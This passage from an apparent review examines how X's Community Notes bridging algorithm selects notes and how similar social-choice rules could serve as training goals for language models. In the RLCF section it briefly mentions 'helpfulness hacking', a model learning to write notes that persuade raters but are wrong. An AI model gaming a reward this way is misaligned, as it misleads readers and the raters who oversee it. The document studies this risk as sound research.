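One of their alternatives, **pairwise disagreement**, counts how often each pair of a statement's supporters disagrees about other statements, without sorting people into fixed groups. A statement scores well if it has many supporters who often disagree with one another.

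Suppose a rating of 4 or 5 counts as support in the example of the sick mother. All five people support the list of local care services. Six of the ten pairs disagree about both keeping the job and moving home, so the list gets a high score. Keeping the job scores zero because its supporters, Ana, Ben and Cem, never disagree with one another.

This method ranked Bayrou first in 2007 and gave much more stable results when votes were missing. But its results still depend on which statements people voted on. If participants added three versions of the advice to move home, disagreement about family duty would count for more, just as near-duplicate answers can change a Borda score. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements, but someone would then have to decide which disagreements matter.

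Researchers who study Community Notes make similar choices. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) describes each rater's viewpoint with 200 numbers, instead of the one X uses, and applies cut-offs to class raters as similar to the note writer, opposed or neither. Two people who look alike on X's single axis could therefore look quite different in this analysis.

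### A second axis of disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues used one axis because they had little data and wanted to avoid fitting noise. A second axis reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more axes as the number of contributors grew, but every scoring model X uses still represents each viewpoint with a single number.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one axis is still enough. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people, giving each person and note a position on two axes.

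Extra axes will always fit some pattern, so Andreou and Sirivianos tested how well each version of the model predicted ratings left out of its training data. They ran the full comparison on a later, smaller release of the data. The typical error was 0.377 with no axes, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third axis reduced it by less than 0.001. When they shuffled the ratings, extra axes didn't improve the predictions, so the improvement on the original data reflects a real pattern in how people rate notes.

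The main axis has been interpreted as left–right politics. The other axis separates notes on Ukraine and Covid most strongly and has little to do with immigration, so it has been interpreted as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Some people on the left and the right might share a distrust of official statements about vaccines, even if others with the same politics trust them.

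To test whether the second axis reflected only which topics people rated, Andreou and Sirivianos learned raters' positions without notes on Covid or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on those subjects. Adding a second axis reduced the error by 0.064 for Covid and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis had. People therefore differ in a second way that carries over from one subject to another. This is good evidence for a form of the similarity assumption, because people's ratings on other subjects helped predict their ratings on these.

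The evidence that this second difference is trust in institutions is much weaker. Andreou and Sirivianos inferred the label from the topics and had no survey of what raters trusted. The second axis in the Covid and Ukraine test also correlated only loosely (0.26) with the "trust" axis from the main analysis. Some of the pattern may reflect differences between regions or languages. Bertani and colleagues similarly warn that the original axis describes how people rate notes and doesn't directly measure their ideology.

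### Which notes the second axis affects

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at the fifth of notes that divided raters least along political lines, keeping only those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted these by distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Without the 100-rating minimum, the figures were 45.8% and 2.7%, but that gap was partly because the more divisive notes had fewer ratings.

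These notes had low note terms whether the model had one axis or two, so a two-axis model would not have published them under the current rule either. The fall therefore doesn't show that using one axis kept them from appearing. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the notes may simply be less helpful. Holding back notes that divide people over trust is also reasonable for a rule meant to reward agreement, even if those notes don't divide people over politics.

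The one-axis model loses the reason for the low score. It records a note as only mildly partisan and not very helpful, even though people at one end of the second axis may have found it very helpful. A developer who looked only at these scores could not tell whether one group valued the note or everyone found it mediocre.

Using only one axis could also cause the algorithm to miss real agreement. Suppose everyone who rates a note is on the political left, but half of them trust public health agencies and half don't. If they all find the note helpful, it has bridged a real divide, but the one-axis model treats them as like-minded and gives the note little credit. The published figures don't measure how often this happens because they cover only notes that split people on the second axis.

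Adding a second axis to the formula would not by itself solve this problem. In the idealised example with penalties, all these raters would still be at the same point on the political axis, so the model would still attribute most of the note's support to politics. X would also have to change its publishing rule, either to require agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or to accept agreement across either one, which would be more permissive. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

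The people who rate most often strongly influence which divides the algorithm finds. The most active 1% of raters supplied 23% of the ratings, and the most active 10% supplied 62%. If their disagreements differ from other people's, the algorithm may find divides that matter less to everyone else.

Note writers also tend to take sides. About 71% of notes were on the same side of the political axis as their authors, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 9.4% of strongly partisan raters had written at least three notes that averaged close to the political centre. Bridging can select only from the notes that people write. Agreement is also easier to find on some subjects than others, and X published 27% of notes about scams and fraud but only 7% of those about immigration.

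### When there are too few raters

It isn't possible to tell whether a note appeals to both sides until people from both sides have rated it, which takes longer in a language with few contributors. Andreou and Sirivianos compared ten language groups, which they identified by their alphabets and accented letters. They calculated how often X published each group's notes, then estimated what the rate would be if those notes had received as many ratings as notes in general.

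| | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

Before the adjustment, only Hindi and Greek notes had a lower publication rate than notes in general. Afterwards, only Hindi notes did. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that Greek notes mainly suffer from a shortage of ratings, not from unfair treatment by the formula. Small communities don't always have low publication rates. Korean had the fewest notes of the ten groups, but one of the higher rates even before the adjustment.

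The adjustment may make the formula look fairer than it is, because publication attracts ratings. Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings were less likely to be published than other notes with similar numbers of ratings, while those with more than 100 were more likely to be. Some of the notes with more than 100 may have reached that number only because X had already published them. Greek notes also make up only 0.08% of the notes in the data, which is a clearer problem and one that no adjustment to the publication rate can fix.

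Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in these languages and suggest machine translation so that speakers of other languages can rate the notes. Translation would bring in more ratings, but the new raters might disagree about different things. A note could then win approval from both sides of an American political divide without anyone checking whether it bridges a Greek one. Lowering the threshold for small languages would be riskier, because a coordinated group needs fewer people to dominate a small pool of raters.

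## What bridging does to raters and to what gets published

Community Notes contributors know roughly how X uses their ratings, so a new formula can change how they rate as well as which notes appear. Two changes in 2022 let researchers look for both effects. At the end of February, X replaced majority voting with bridging. In September, it began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdicts on notes, and using those scores to decide who could write notes.

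### After the switch to bridging

Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch (4,139 English-language notes and 2,196 raters) with the seven months after it (4,666 notes and 2,171 raters). After the switch, a banner on the rating screen told contributors that a note needed agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed.

When the researchers fitted the bridging formula to the first period, raters fell into two distinct camps on the polarity axis. After the switch, the camps became less distinct month by month, which is consistent with people gradually adapting to the new rule.

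The researchers also studied how contributors rated each other, recording a positive link if a rater mostly liked a writer's notes and a negative link if the rater mostly didn't. They then looked for the way of dividing contributors into two camps that left the fewest contradictions, meaning positive links between camps or negative links within one. Before the switch, there were 26% as many contradictions as there would have been if the likes and dislikes had been shuffled at random, and afterwards there were 35% as many. The share of negative links also rose, from 32% to 39%. Contributors became more critical of one another, but their criticism followed the two camps less closely.

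Newcomers explain part of this, because twice as many people rated notes in the second period. Among raters active in both periods, the shift on the polarity axis was smaller but still clear. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove bridging caused the shift, since no comparable group of contributors kept the old rule.

The study's evidence that notes improved is weak. Outside evaluators compared 160 notes and preferred those written after the switch, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The notes were also chosen without regard to whether the algorithm had published them, so the comparison can't show whether bridging selects better ones.

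### What published notes do to misleading posts

The evidence that published notes reduce sharing is much stronger. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, collected repost counts for 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts that had a published note with similar posts that had only unpublished notes, then compared how reposting changed once the note appeared. On average, a note cut later reposts by 61.2%. The effect was almost identical for left-leaning and right-leaning users (62.5% and 62.6%), a desirable result for a system that selects notes for their appeal to both sides. It was weaker for political posts and for influential accounts.

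Most notes appear too late to have their full effect on reposts. The median note appeared 18 hours after the post, but a typical post received half of its reposts from the first 36 hours within about six hours. Notes therefore prevented only 14.9% of all reposts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have prevented 52.3%. Bridging probably contributes to the delay, because a note can't appear until raters from both sides have rated it.

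Notes also affect the people they correct, though perhaps not for long. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold, and estimated that a published note raises the odds of the author deleting the post by 94%. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared posts from the four days before and after a correction and found no sign of a drop in misleading posts by the corrected users.

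All these results compare having a note with not having one. They show that the notes that bridging selects are useful, but another way of selecting notes might do as well or better.

### Scoring contributors by agreement

The system X introduced in September 2022 gives each contributor a score called Rating Impact. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful", and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers lose that ability if at least three of their last five notes end up rated "not helpful".

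Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (*Auditing the Auditors*, 2026) argue that this pushes people in the smaller camp to rate notes the way they expect the verdict to go. They reran the algorithm on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, treating 1 October 2022 as the start of the new system. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained in it moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after that date, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's position and how the rater judged it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

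Attention also moved away from contested subjects such as politics and public health. Their share of the posts that received new notes fell by 3.4 percentage points in the first 12 weeks. Raters in the smaller camp reduced the share of their ratings that went to contested notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The proportion of posts that got a helpful note roughly doubled for contested subjects, from 6.1% to 12.6%, but more than tripled for other subjects, from 6.2% to 19.9%.

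The shift in attention could happen even if everyone rates sincerely. Many notes on contested subjects never get a verdict, and rating those notes adds nothing to a contributor's score. A contributor who wants to write notes can build up a score faster by rating notes about scams.

### The argument that scoring distorts the results

Alimohammadi and colleagues use a mathematical model to show what happens if contributors do adjust their ratings. Each contributor has a private opinion of a note, r, and an expectation of the verdict, m. They dislike misreporting their opinion, but they also dislike missing the verdict. If both costs grow with the square of the gap, the best rating to give is

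$$a = \rho\, r + (1 - \rho)\, m$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on honesty. The model assumes that ρ is lower for more controversial notes. Suppose someone privately gives a note 0.2 and expects a verdict of 0.8. With ρ at 0.9 they report 0.26, and with ρ at 0.4 they report 0.56.

The bridging formula recovers each note's true helpfulness if every rater is honest, given enough data and some technical conditions. If some raters aren't honest, at least one note's score stays wrong no matter how much data there is. The formula also misplaces raters. Someone whose true position is f appears, on average, at wf + (1 − w)c, where c is a point on the larger camp's side and w falls as people conform more. With w at 0.6 and c at 0.3, a rater at −0.5 appears at −0.18, and one at −0.1 appears at +0.06, on the larger camp's side.

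This could cause two opposite errors in bridging. If the algorithm places moderate members of the smaller camp in the larger one, it no longer counts their approval as coming from the other side. If people still in the smaller camp approve a note only because they expect it to win, the note seems to bridge a divide when it doesn't.

The model assumes that people care about matching the verdict, so it can describe the consequences of conformity but can't show that conformity happened. It also takes the expected verdict as given instead of deriving it from what everyone reports. The assumption about controversial notes is the most doubtful. If people expect a controversial note to remain without a verdict, they have less reason to hide their opinion of it, and ρ could be higher for such notes.

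### Rewarding consistency instead

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting contributors by how predictable their ratings are. Their algorithm fits the usual formula, measures how far each person's ratings are from its predictions, and fits the formula again with each person's weight divided by their average squared error. Someone whose ratings are typically 0.1 away from the prediction counts nine times as much as someone whose ratings are typically 0.3 away. A person who often disagrees with the majority can keep full influence if their ratings are predictable.

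The researchers tested this on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, using each week's model to predict the next week's ratings. The average error fell by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. This difference suggests that the new version mainly improves predictions for people who were already fairly predictable.

The proposal preserves part of bridging's purpose, because a note still needs a high note term, which one side can't easily produce alone. But it could reduce the influence of people who approve notes from the other side. Suppose one rater approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other. A second rater also approves all of their own side's notes, but accepts half of the other side's after checking the sources. The formula predicts the first rater's ratings almost perfectly. Unless other people like the same notes as the second rater, it can do little better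 than predict 0.5 for each note from the other side, and it will be wrong by 0.5 every time. The second rater therefore gets less weight, even though bridging depends on people approving the other side's notes.

The example also shows that the method doesn't fully separate consistency from agreement. The formula estimates how helpful a note is from everyone's ratings, so a rater whose judgments of quality differ from other people's looks unpredictable. A rater whose disagreements fall on the second axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found might also look unpredictable, because a one-axis formula can't represent those disagreements.

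The test measured prediction errors, so it doesn't show which notes would appear or whether both camps would like them. Alimohammadi and colleagues also leave open how contributors would respond if X adopted the method. They might then gain influence by voting predictably along party lines.

### Separating the ranking rule from the scores

Contributor scores were introduced only in the last month of Bertani and colleagues' data, which end on 30 September 2022, so nearly all the change they recorded came before the scores could have had much effect. This makes their data better evidence about the ranking rule, but it undermines their suggestion that negative ratings increased because new contributors found them an easy way to raise their scores.

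Bridging was already in use throughout the period that Alimohammadi and colleagues studied, which helps isolate the effect of the scores. However, the camps had been growing less distinct since March, so that trend may explain some of the later movement. The 1,202 long-standing raters provide the best evidence of a separate effect, because the link between their positions and their ratings was fairly stable before October and then weakened steadily.

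Two other changes could plausibly explain even that evidence. Community Notes launched publicly on 6 October 2022, five days after the cut-off date, and the company relaxed its definition of "helpful" at around the same time. Either change could have affected which notes people wrote and how they rated them. Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of newcomers by showing that existing raters' positions shifted more than new raters' did. But newcomers also had to earn a score before they could write notes, so they had at least as much reason to conform.

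Bertani and colleagues interpret a move towards the centre as falling polarisation, while Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret a similar move as people hiding their disagreement. Neither group knows what the raters privately thought. X could find out by asking some contributors for ratings that don't affect their scores.

The ranking rule can also discourage contributors without penalizing them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that having a note published makes people write more notes later, but only about 10% of notes are published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of notes published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023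 to 44% in late 2024. If notes on divisive subjects fail most often, the people who write them are probably the most likely to give up.

### Why published notes disappear

X keeps updating a note's score after publishing it, so a note can disappear if later ratings are worse. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 published notes until July 2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified users or left-leaning authors.

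They then compared ratings in the four hours before and after publication. For every 15 minutes, they counted a note's positive ratings minus its negative ones, and grouped raters by how similar their past ratings were to the note writer's:

| Raters' views compared with the writer's | Share of ratings | Change after publication, notes that stayed | Change after publication, notes that disappeared |
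|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 26.5% | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Neither similar nor opposed | 65.6% | +0.07 | +0.29 |
| Opposed | 7.9% | −0.01 | −0.08 |

The notes that disappeared gained more support than the others but also met more opposition. The extra support would have helped them under an ordinary vote, but under bridging, support from like-minded people counts for little, and a few objections from the other side can cancel it. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposed raters' later ratings, these notes' scores rose sharply.

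Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic rating, and less because they are poor. The role of rating is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that poor quality matters less. Removing a note's critics would raise the score of a bad note too. Some notes probably also crossed the threshold by luck when they had few ratings, and would have dropped back as more arrived.

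It isn't clear that publication makes individual raters more partisan, either. The measure is a difference between two counts, so it grows when more people rate a note, even if they split the same way as before. Publication increased the number of ratings by 17% for notes that stayed and 90% for notes that disappeared. Many of the notes that disappeared may have reached a larger audience that already disagreed.

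Opponents can block a note even when they rate in good faith, but some may act in bad faith. In simulations, Truong and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to biased or coordinated raters.

### Elections in four countries

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from around the world. For 13 countries, they estimated X users' politics from the members of parliament those users followed. This method relies on homophily, but its results largely agreed with those of Community Notes. A user's position in the follower network predicted well which side of the polarity axis the notes on their posts would fall on. In some countries, including Japan and Brazil, the axis also reflected attitudes towards elites.

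The algorithm therefore finds a real political divide in each country, which also means that it withholds notes on the subjects that divide people most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
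| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation, which implies that X should have published more of the election notes. The rates alone can't show that, since election notes might more often be wrong or argumentative. But other evidence suggests that accurate notes go unpublished. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. In the United States, notes that cited professional fact-checkers had a higher publication rate than average, but it was still only 21%.

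*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour that spread on X in June 2026, claiming that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Contributors proposed about fifty notes to correct it, but X published none of them because raters couldn't agree.

X partly controls how many such notes stay hidden. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the number depends on the publication threshold and on how heavily the formula penalises each term. X could lower the threshold for everyone, but it would then publish more partisan notes as well.

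### Who gains a veto and who loses visibility

Bridging protects a political minority from having the majority's notes imposed on it, because a large camp can no longer publish notes alone. But it also lets each of the two main camps block the other's notes. The smaller camp needs only enough active raters for the algorithm to model it as one side of the main divide.

Minorities outside the main divide don't have this veto, and small language communities can have too few raters to get their own notes published. Minorities can also be the subject of a dispute without being a party to it. If one large camp likes a false claim about immigrants, its raters can block the correction, while immigrants may be too few or too politically divided to block any notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes few notes about immigration, but their figures don't show how many of the hidden notes were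 accurate.

Raters can veto a corrective note but not the post it corrects, so when they block a note, the misleading post keeps spreading without the 61% reduction in reposts that the note would have brought. Bridging can therefore entrench false beliefs that are popular in either camp, including the smaller one, whereas a reward model that favours the majority's preferred answer entrenches the majority's view.

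Publishing notes only where people agree could make misleading posts whose notes stay hidden more believable. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Someone who often sees notes on scams might assume that an election rumour without a note has passed the same check.

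## Bridging, minimum guarantees and diversity as training goals for language models

Community Notes can choose only among notes that people have already written. If developers use a similar selection rule as a reward, a language model learns to write whatever the rule favours. Such a reward could promote bridging, protect the group that does worst, or preserve several views instead of settling on one.

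### One example, several winners

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers, P, S and Q, to a question that divides its users into three groups. The groups score the answers from 0 to 10:

| Answer | 60% of users | 30% of users | 10% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7.6 |
| S | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

P has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda score if people always choose the answer they like more (0.65, against 0.60 for S and 0.25 for Q), so a standard reward model would favour it too. Other training goals can lead elsewhere:

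| Training goal | What users get | What developers must know about who is alike |
|---|---|---|
| The highest average | P | Nothing |
| Approval from both large groups (bridging) | S | Who is on which side, from labels or a learned axis |
| The best result for the worst-off group (maximin) | Q | Who is in each group, from labels or clustering |
| An answer that no alternative beats by majority (Nash learning) | P | Nothing |
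| Views in proportion to their support | P for 60%, S for 30%, Q for 10% | Nothing to learn the views, but something about each user to match them |

Even the goals marked "nothing" assume that the people who give feedback resemble the people who will use the chatbot. They also require a model that sometimes writes each of the three answers, so methods such as negatively correlated sampling matter whichever goal developers choose.

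### Training on feedback from people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) would use the Community Notes formula as a reward. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed it with staff from X in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Developers would first train a model to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft note. They would put these simulated ratings into the formula to estimate the note term, the part of a note's support that doesn't depend on raters' viewpoints. Reinforcement learning would then make drafts with high estimates more likely. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appear.

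RLCF would add a second similarity assumption to the one in the bridging formula, because its reward model would predict a rater's opinion from the ratings of similar people. If the polarity axis separated the two large groups in the example, S would earn the highest reward. The 10% who score S at 0 might fall near the middle of the axis, where their objections would have little effect on its reward.

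Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only on this reward would settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. They also describe the risk of "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write notes that persuade raters but are wrong. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the method.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI-written notes on X's own raters. Their AI writer used ordinary language models with detailed instructions and no training on community feedback. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

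For bridging, the difference between political groups matters more than the average rating. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, and Li and Bakker's main statistical model implies that people further to the right preferred the human notes.

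X showed 13% of the AI notes publicly and 18% of the human ones. These rates are not directly comparable, because the AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes therefore tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average note term (0.21 against 0.18).

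Raters did not seem to find the AI notes vague. Critical raters said about equally often that AI and human notes missed key points, and raters who liked a note were more likely to praise its sources if an AI had written it. The AI notes' distinctive fault was that critical raters more often thought they weren't needed (37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. A model can therefore appeal to both sides without being vague, although training directly on the bridging score could still make it vaguer.

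X has since deployed a trained AI writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Community Writer, which drafts notes with two language models. One of them, CN Grok, had extra training based on what people had previously found helpful. This resembles RLCF, but the training may not have rewarded an estimated note term.

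In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed publicly, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. For 42% of posts with a public note, no human had proposed one. People with different views are clearly willing to approve AI-written notes in large numbers.

It is harder to tell how much the training contributed, because the Community Writer also predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, discards drafts that look unpromising and deletes notes after a few bad ratings. Miller and colleagues designed these steps to save raters' time, but the steps probably also steer the system away from divisive subjects. A model that learned mainly from its successes would then see few examples of agreement on those subjects.

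### Drafting statements that opponents can endorse

Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024 to help groups write a shared statement on a divisive question. A language model drafts several complete statements, a voting procedure selects one, and the participants' criticisms guide another round. Real groups have used it, and Nasipuri and colleagues looked for overruled majorities in the participants' rankings.

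A vote can choose only among the drafts on offer, so the language model partly sets the agenda. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tried to make the drafting itself fair. They represent each participant by a language model that developers have either fine-tuned to that person's views or prompted with them. Participant i's score for a statement is the logarithm of the probability that i's model would write it, which is a sum over its words or parts of words:

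$$U_i = \sum_t \log \pi_i(\text{word}_t \mid \text{the text so far})$$

A search procedure builds the statement piece by piece, looking for the one whose lowest score is highest. Suppose Ana's model would write one statement with probability 0.04 and Dora's with probability 0.0001. For a second statement, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.005. The first has the higher average, but the search ranks the second higher because its lowest score is 0.005, compared with 0.0001 for the first.

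Blair and Larson report that their search served the worst-off participant better than the Habermas Machine did. Those participants were language models standing in for people, so real people might not prefer the new statements. Each model also has to fill in whatever its person left unsaid, using only what other people have written. This brings back the similarity assumption without any explicit groups, along with the risk of stereotyping that Zhong and colleagues found.

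The scoring also encourages blandness. Each extra word multiplies a statement's probability by a number no greater than 1, so adding words can never raise anyone's score. Unless developers correct for length, the method favours short statements in predictable language.

Blair and Larson's other method draws a statement at random, with odds that maximise the product of the participants' expected scores, which economists call Nash welfare. With these odds, no group could do better by taking only its proportional share of the draws and choosing the statements for that share.

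For the 60%, 30% and 10% groups, this method gives P 80% of the time and S 20%. The smallest group's expected score is 3.2, well above the guaranteed 0.6, which is the most it could secure if it controlled a tenth of the draws and got nothing from the rest. Yet the method never gives that group's favourite answer, Q. A guarantee in proportion to size may provide little protection for a small group.

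### Training for the worst-off group

Maximin ranks options by the score of the worst-off group. The lowest score is 4 under P and 0 under S, while Q gives every group a 6, so Q ranks first. Compared with P, Q raises two groups from 4 to 6 and lowers the largest group from 10 to 6.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made this a training goal:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_u(y)\right]$$

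Here π is the language model, y is an answer it writes and r_u is the reward for group u. Training also includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The method doesn't need group labels, but developers must decide how many groups to look for. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of language model training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

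Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a single reward must differ from a group's own reward. The bound is larger when the group is more distinctive and when it makes up a smaller share of the population. They illustrated this with annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, it predicted 42%, which is worse than guessing.

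They then trained versions of Tulu2-7B, a small language model, on three pairs of opposing preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each version's answers suited a group better than the original model's did. The figures below are for the group that was in the minority when the sizes were unequal:

| Preferences | Maximin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 60% | 52% | 45% |
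| Second pair | 56% | 54% | 46% |
| Third pair | 56% | 53% | 45% |

The gap between the first and last columns overstates the benefit of maximin, because the maximin version learned from equal groups. The middle column is the fairer comparison, and it shows gains of 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test questions, gains of that size could be due to chance, although all three comparisons favored maximin. The larger groups did not do worse. The annotators were simulated and fell neatly into two groups, which real annotators may not.

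The result of maximin can depend on how developers divide people into groups. If the clustering put the smallest group in the example together with the largest, the combined group would score S at 6.9 on average. Maximin would then choose S, which the smallest group scores at 0. Splitting groups more finely can give one person too much influence. If developers separated out one person in a thousand who scored P at 1 and the other answers at 0, maximin would choose P because of that person's scores.

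Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which pairwise choices don't provide. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the smallest group's scores would fit its choices equally well if 10 were added to each. That group would then no longer look worst off, and maximin would again choose S. Developers have to align the scales themselves, and the method they use can determine which option wins.

The data may also contain too little information about each person. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per annotator, developers can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because both produce 50:50 results. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in the population, and developers can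 then optimise for whichever idea of fairness they choose.

Knowing the groups doesn't guarantee success either. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries as groups and trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to predict how each would rank the options in opinion surveys. They tried rewarding the model by its average score across countries, its lowest score, its highest score, and a combination that gives more weight to countries where it has scored poorly so far.

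In one typical comparison, the country with the worst result scored 0.47 out of 1 when training used the average, 0.44 when it used the minimum, and 0.45 when it used the weighted version. (The paper's text gives 0.61 as the weighted version's score for the worst-off country, but its results table lists that figure as the average across countries.) These differences are small, and in some other comparisons the minimum did help the worst-off country most. The results may be mixed because the worst-off country can change from question to question, so training on the minimum keeps pulling the model in different directions.

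### Keeping a mixture when majorities cycle

Nash learning avoids scores altogether. It takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, as Nash welfare does, but the two goals are different. A preference model estimates how often people would prefer one answer to another, and training looks for a language model that holds its own against every rival:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

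The last term is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from π to one from the rival π′. In practice, training compares the model's answers with those from other versions of itself and uses the preference model's judgments as feedback. With a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is what voting theorists call a **maximal lottery**.

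If one answer wins a majority against each of the others, the lottery always picks it. In the example, 70% of people prefer P to S and 60% prefer P to Q, so everyone gets P. Nash learning then protects the smaller groups no better than an average would.

The result changes if no group has a majority. Suppose the same three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users. Then 65% prefer P to S, 75% prefer S to Q and 60% prefer Q to P. These majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's own preferences are consistent. A standard reward model still has to rank the three in order, and if each pair is sampled equally often, it ranks S first, even though 65% of people prefer P to S.

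The maximal lottery gives P half the time, Q 30% of the time and S 20% of the time. Against a chatbot that always gives P, it ties when it draws P, wins 60% of the time when it draws Q and wins 35% of the time when it draws S. Counting a tie as half a win, its overall win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 50%. The same is true against a chatbot that always gives Q or always gives S, so no rival has an advantage.

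This mixture preserves disagreement but isn't proportional representation. S is the favourite of 35% of people but appears only 20% of the time, while Q is the favourite of 25% and appears 30% of the time. The mixture also exists only across many conversations, since someone who asks once gets one answer.

Nash learning doesn't require data on which people are similar, because it uses only the overall share of people who prefer each answer. Its worst-case distortion is also low, and exact copies of an answer don't disturb the lottery. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can disturb it, however slightly they differ.

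### Representing views in proportion

Instead of looking for one best answer or mixture, developers can keep several reward models and give each a weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set **pairwise calibrated** if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it:

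$$\sum_j \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\left[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\right] = \text{share of people who prefer } y \text{ to } z$$

Here α_j is the weight of reward model j, and the bracketed term is 1 if that model scores y higher than the other answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, three reward models that rank the answers as the three groups do, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, satisfy this condition for every pair of answers.

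The method needs only several people's judgments of each pair, with no groups, axis or record of who made which choice. But it can't always recover the views people hold. If half a population ranks the answers P, S, Q and the other half ranks them Q, S, P, every pair splits 50:50. Every pair also splits 50:50 if the halves rank them P, Q, S and S, Q, P. The two populations produce identical data, even though the compromise is S in the first and Q in the second.

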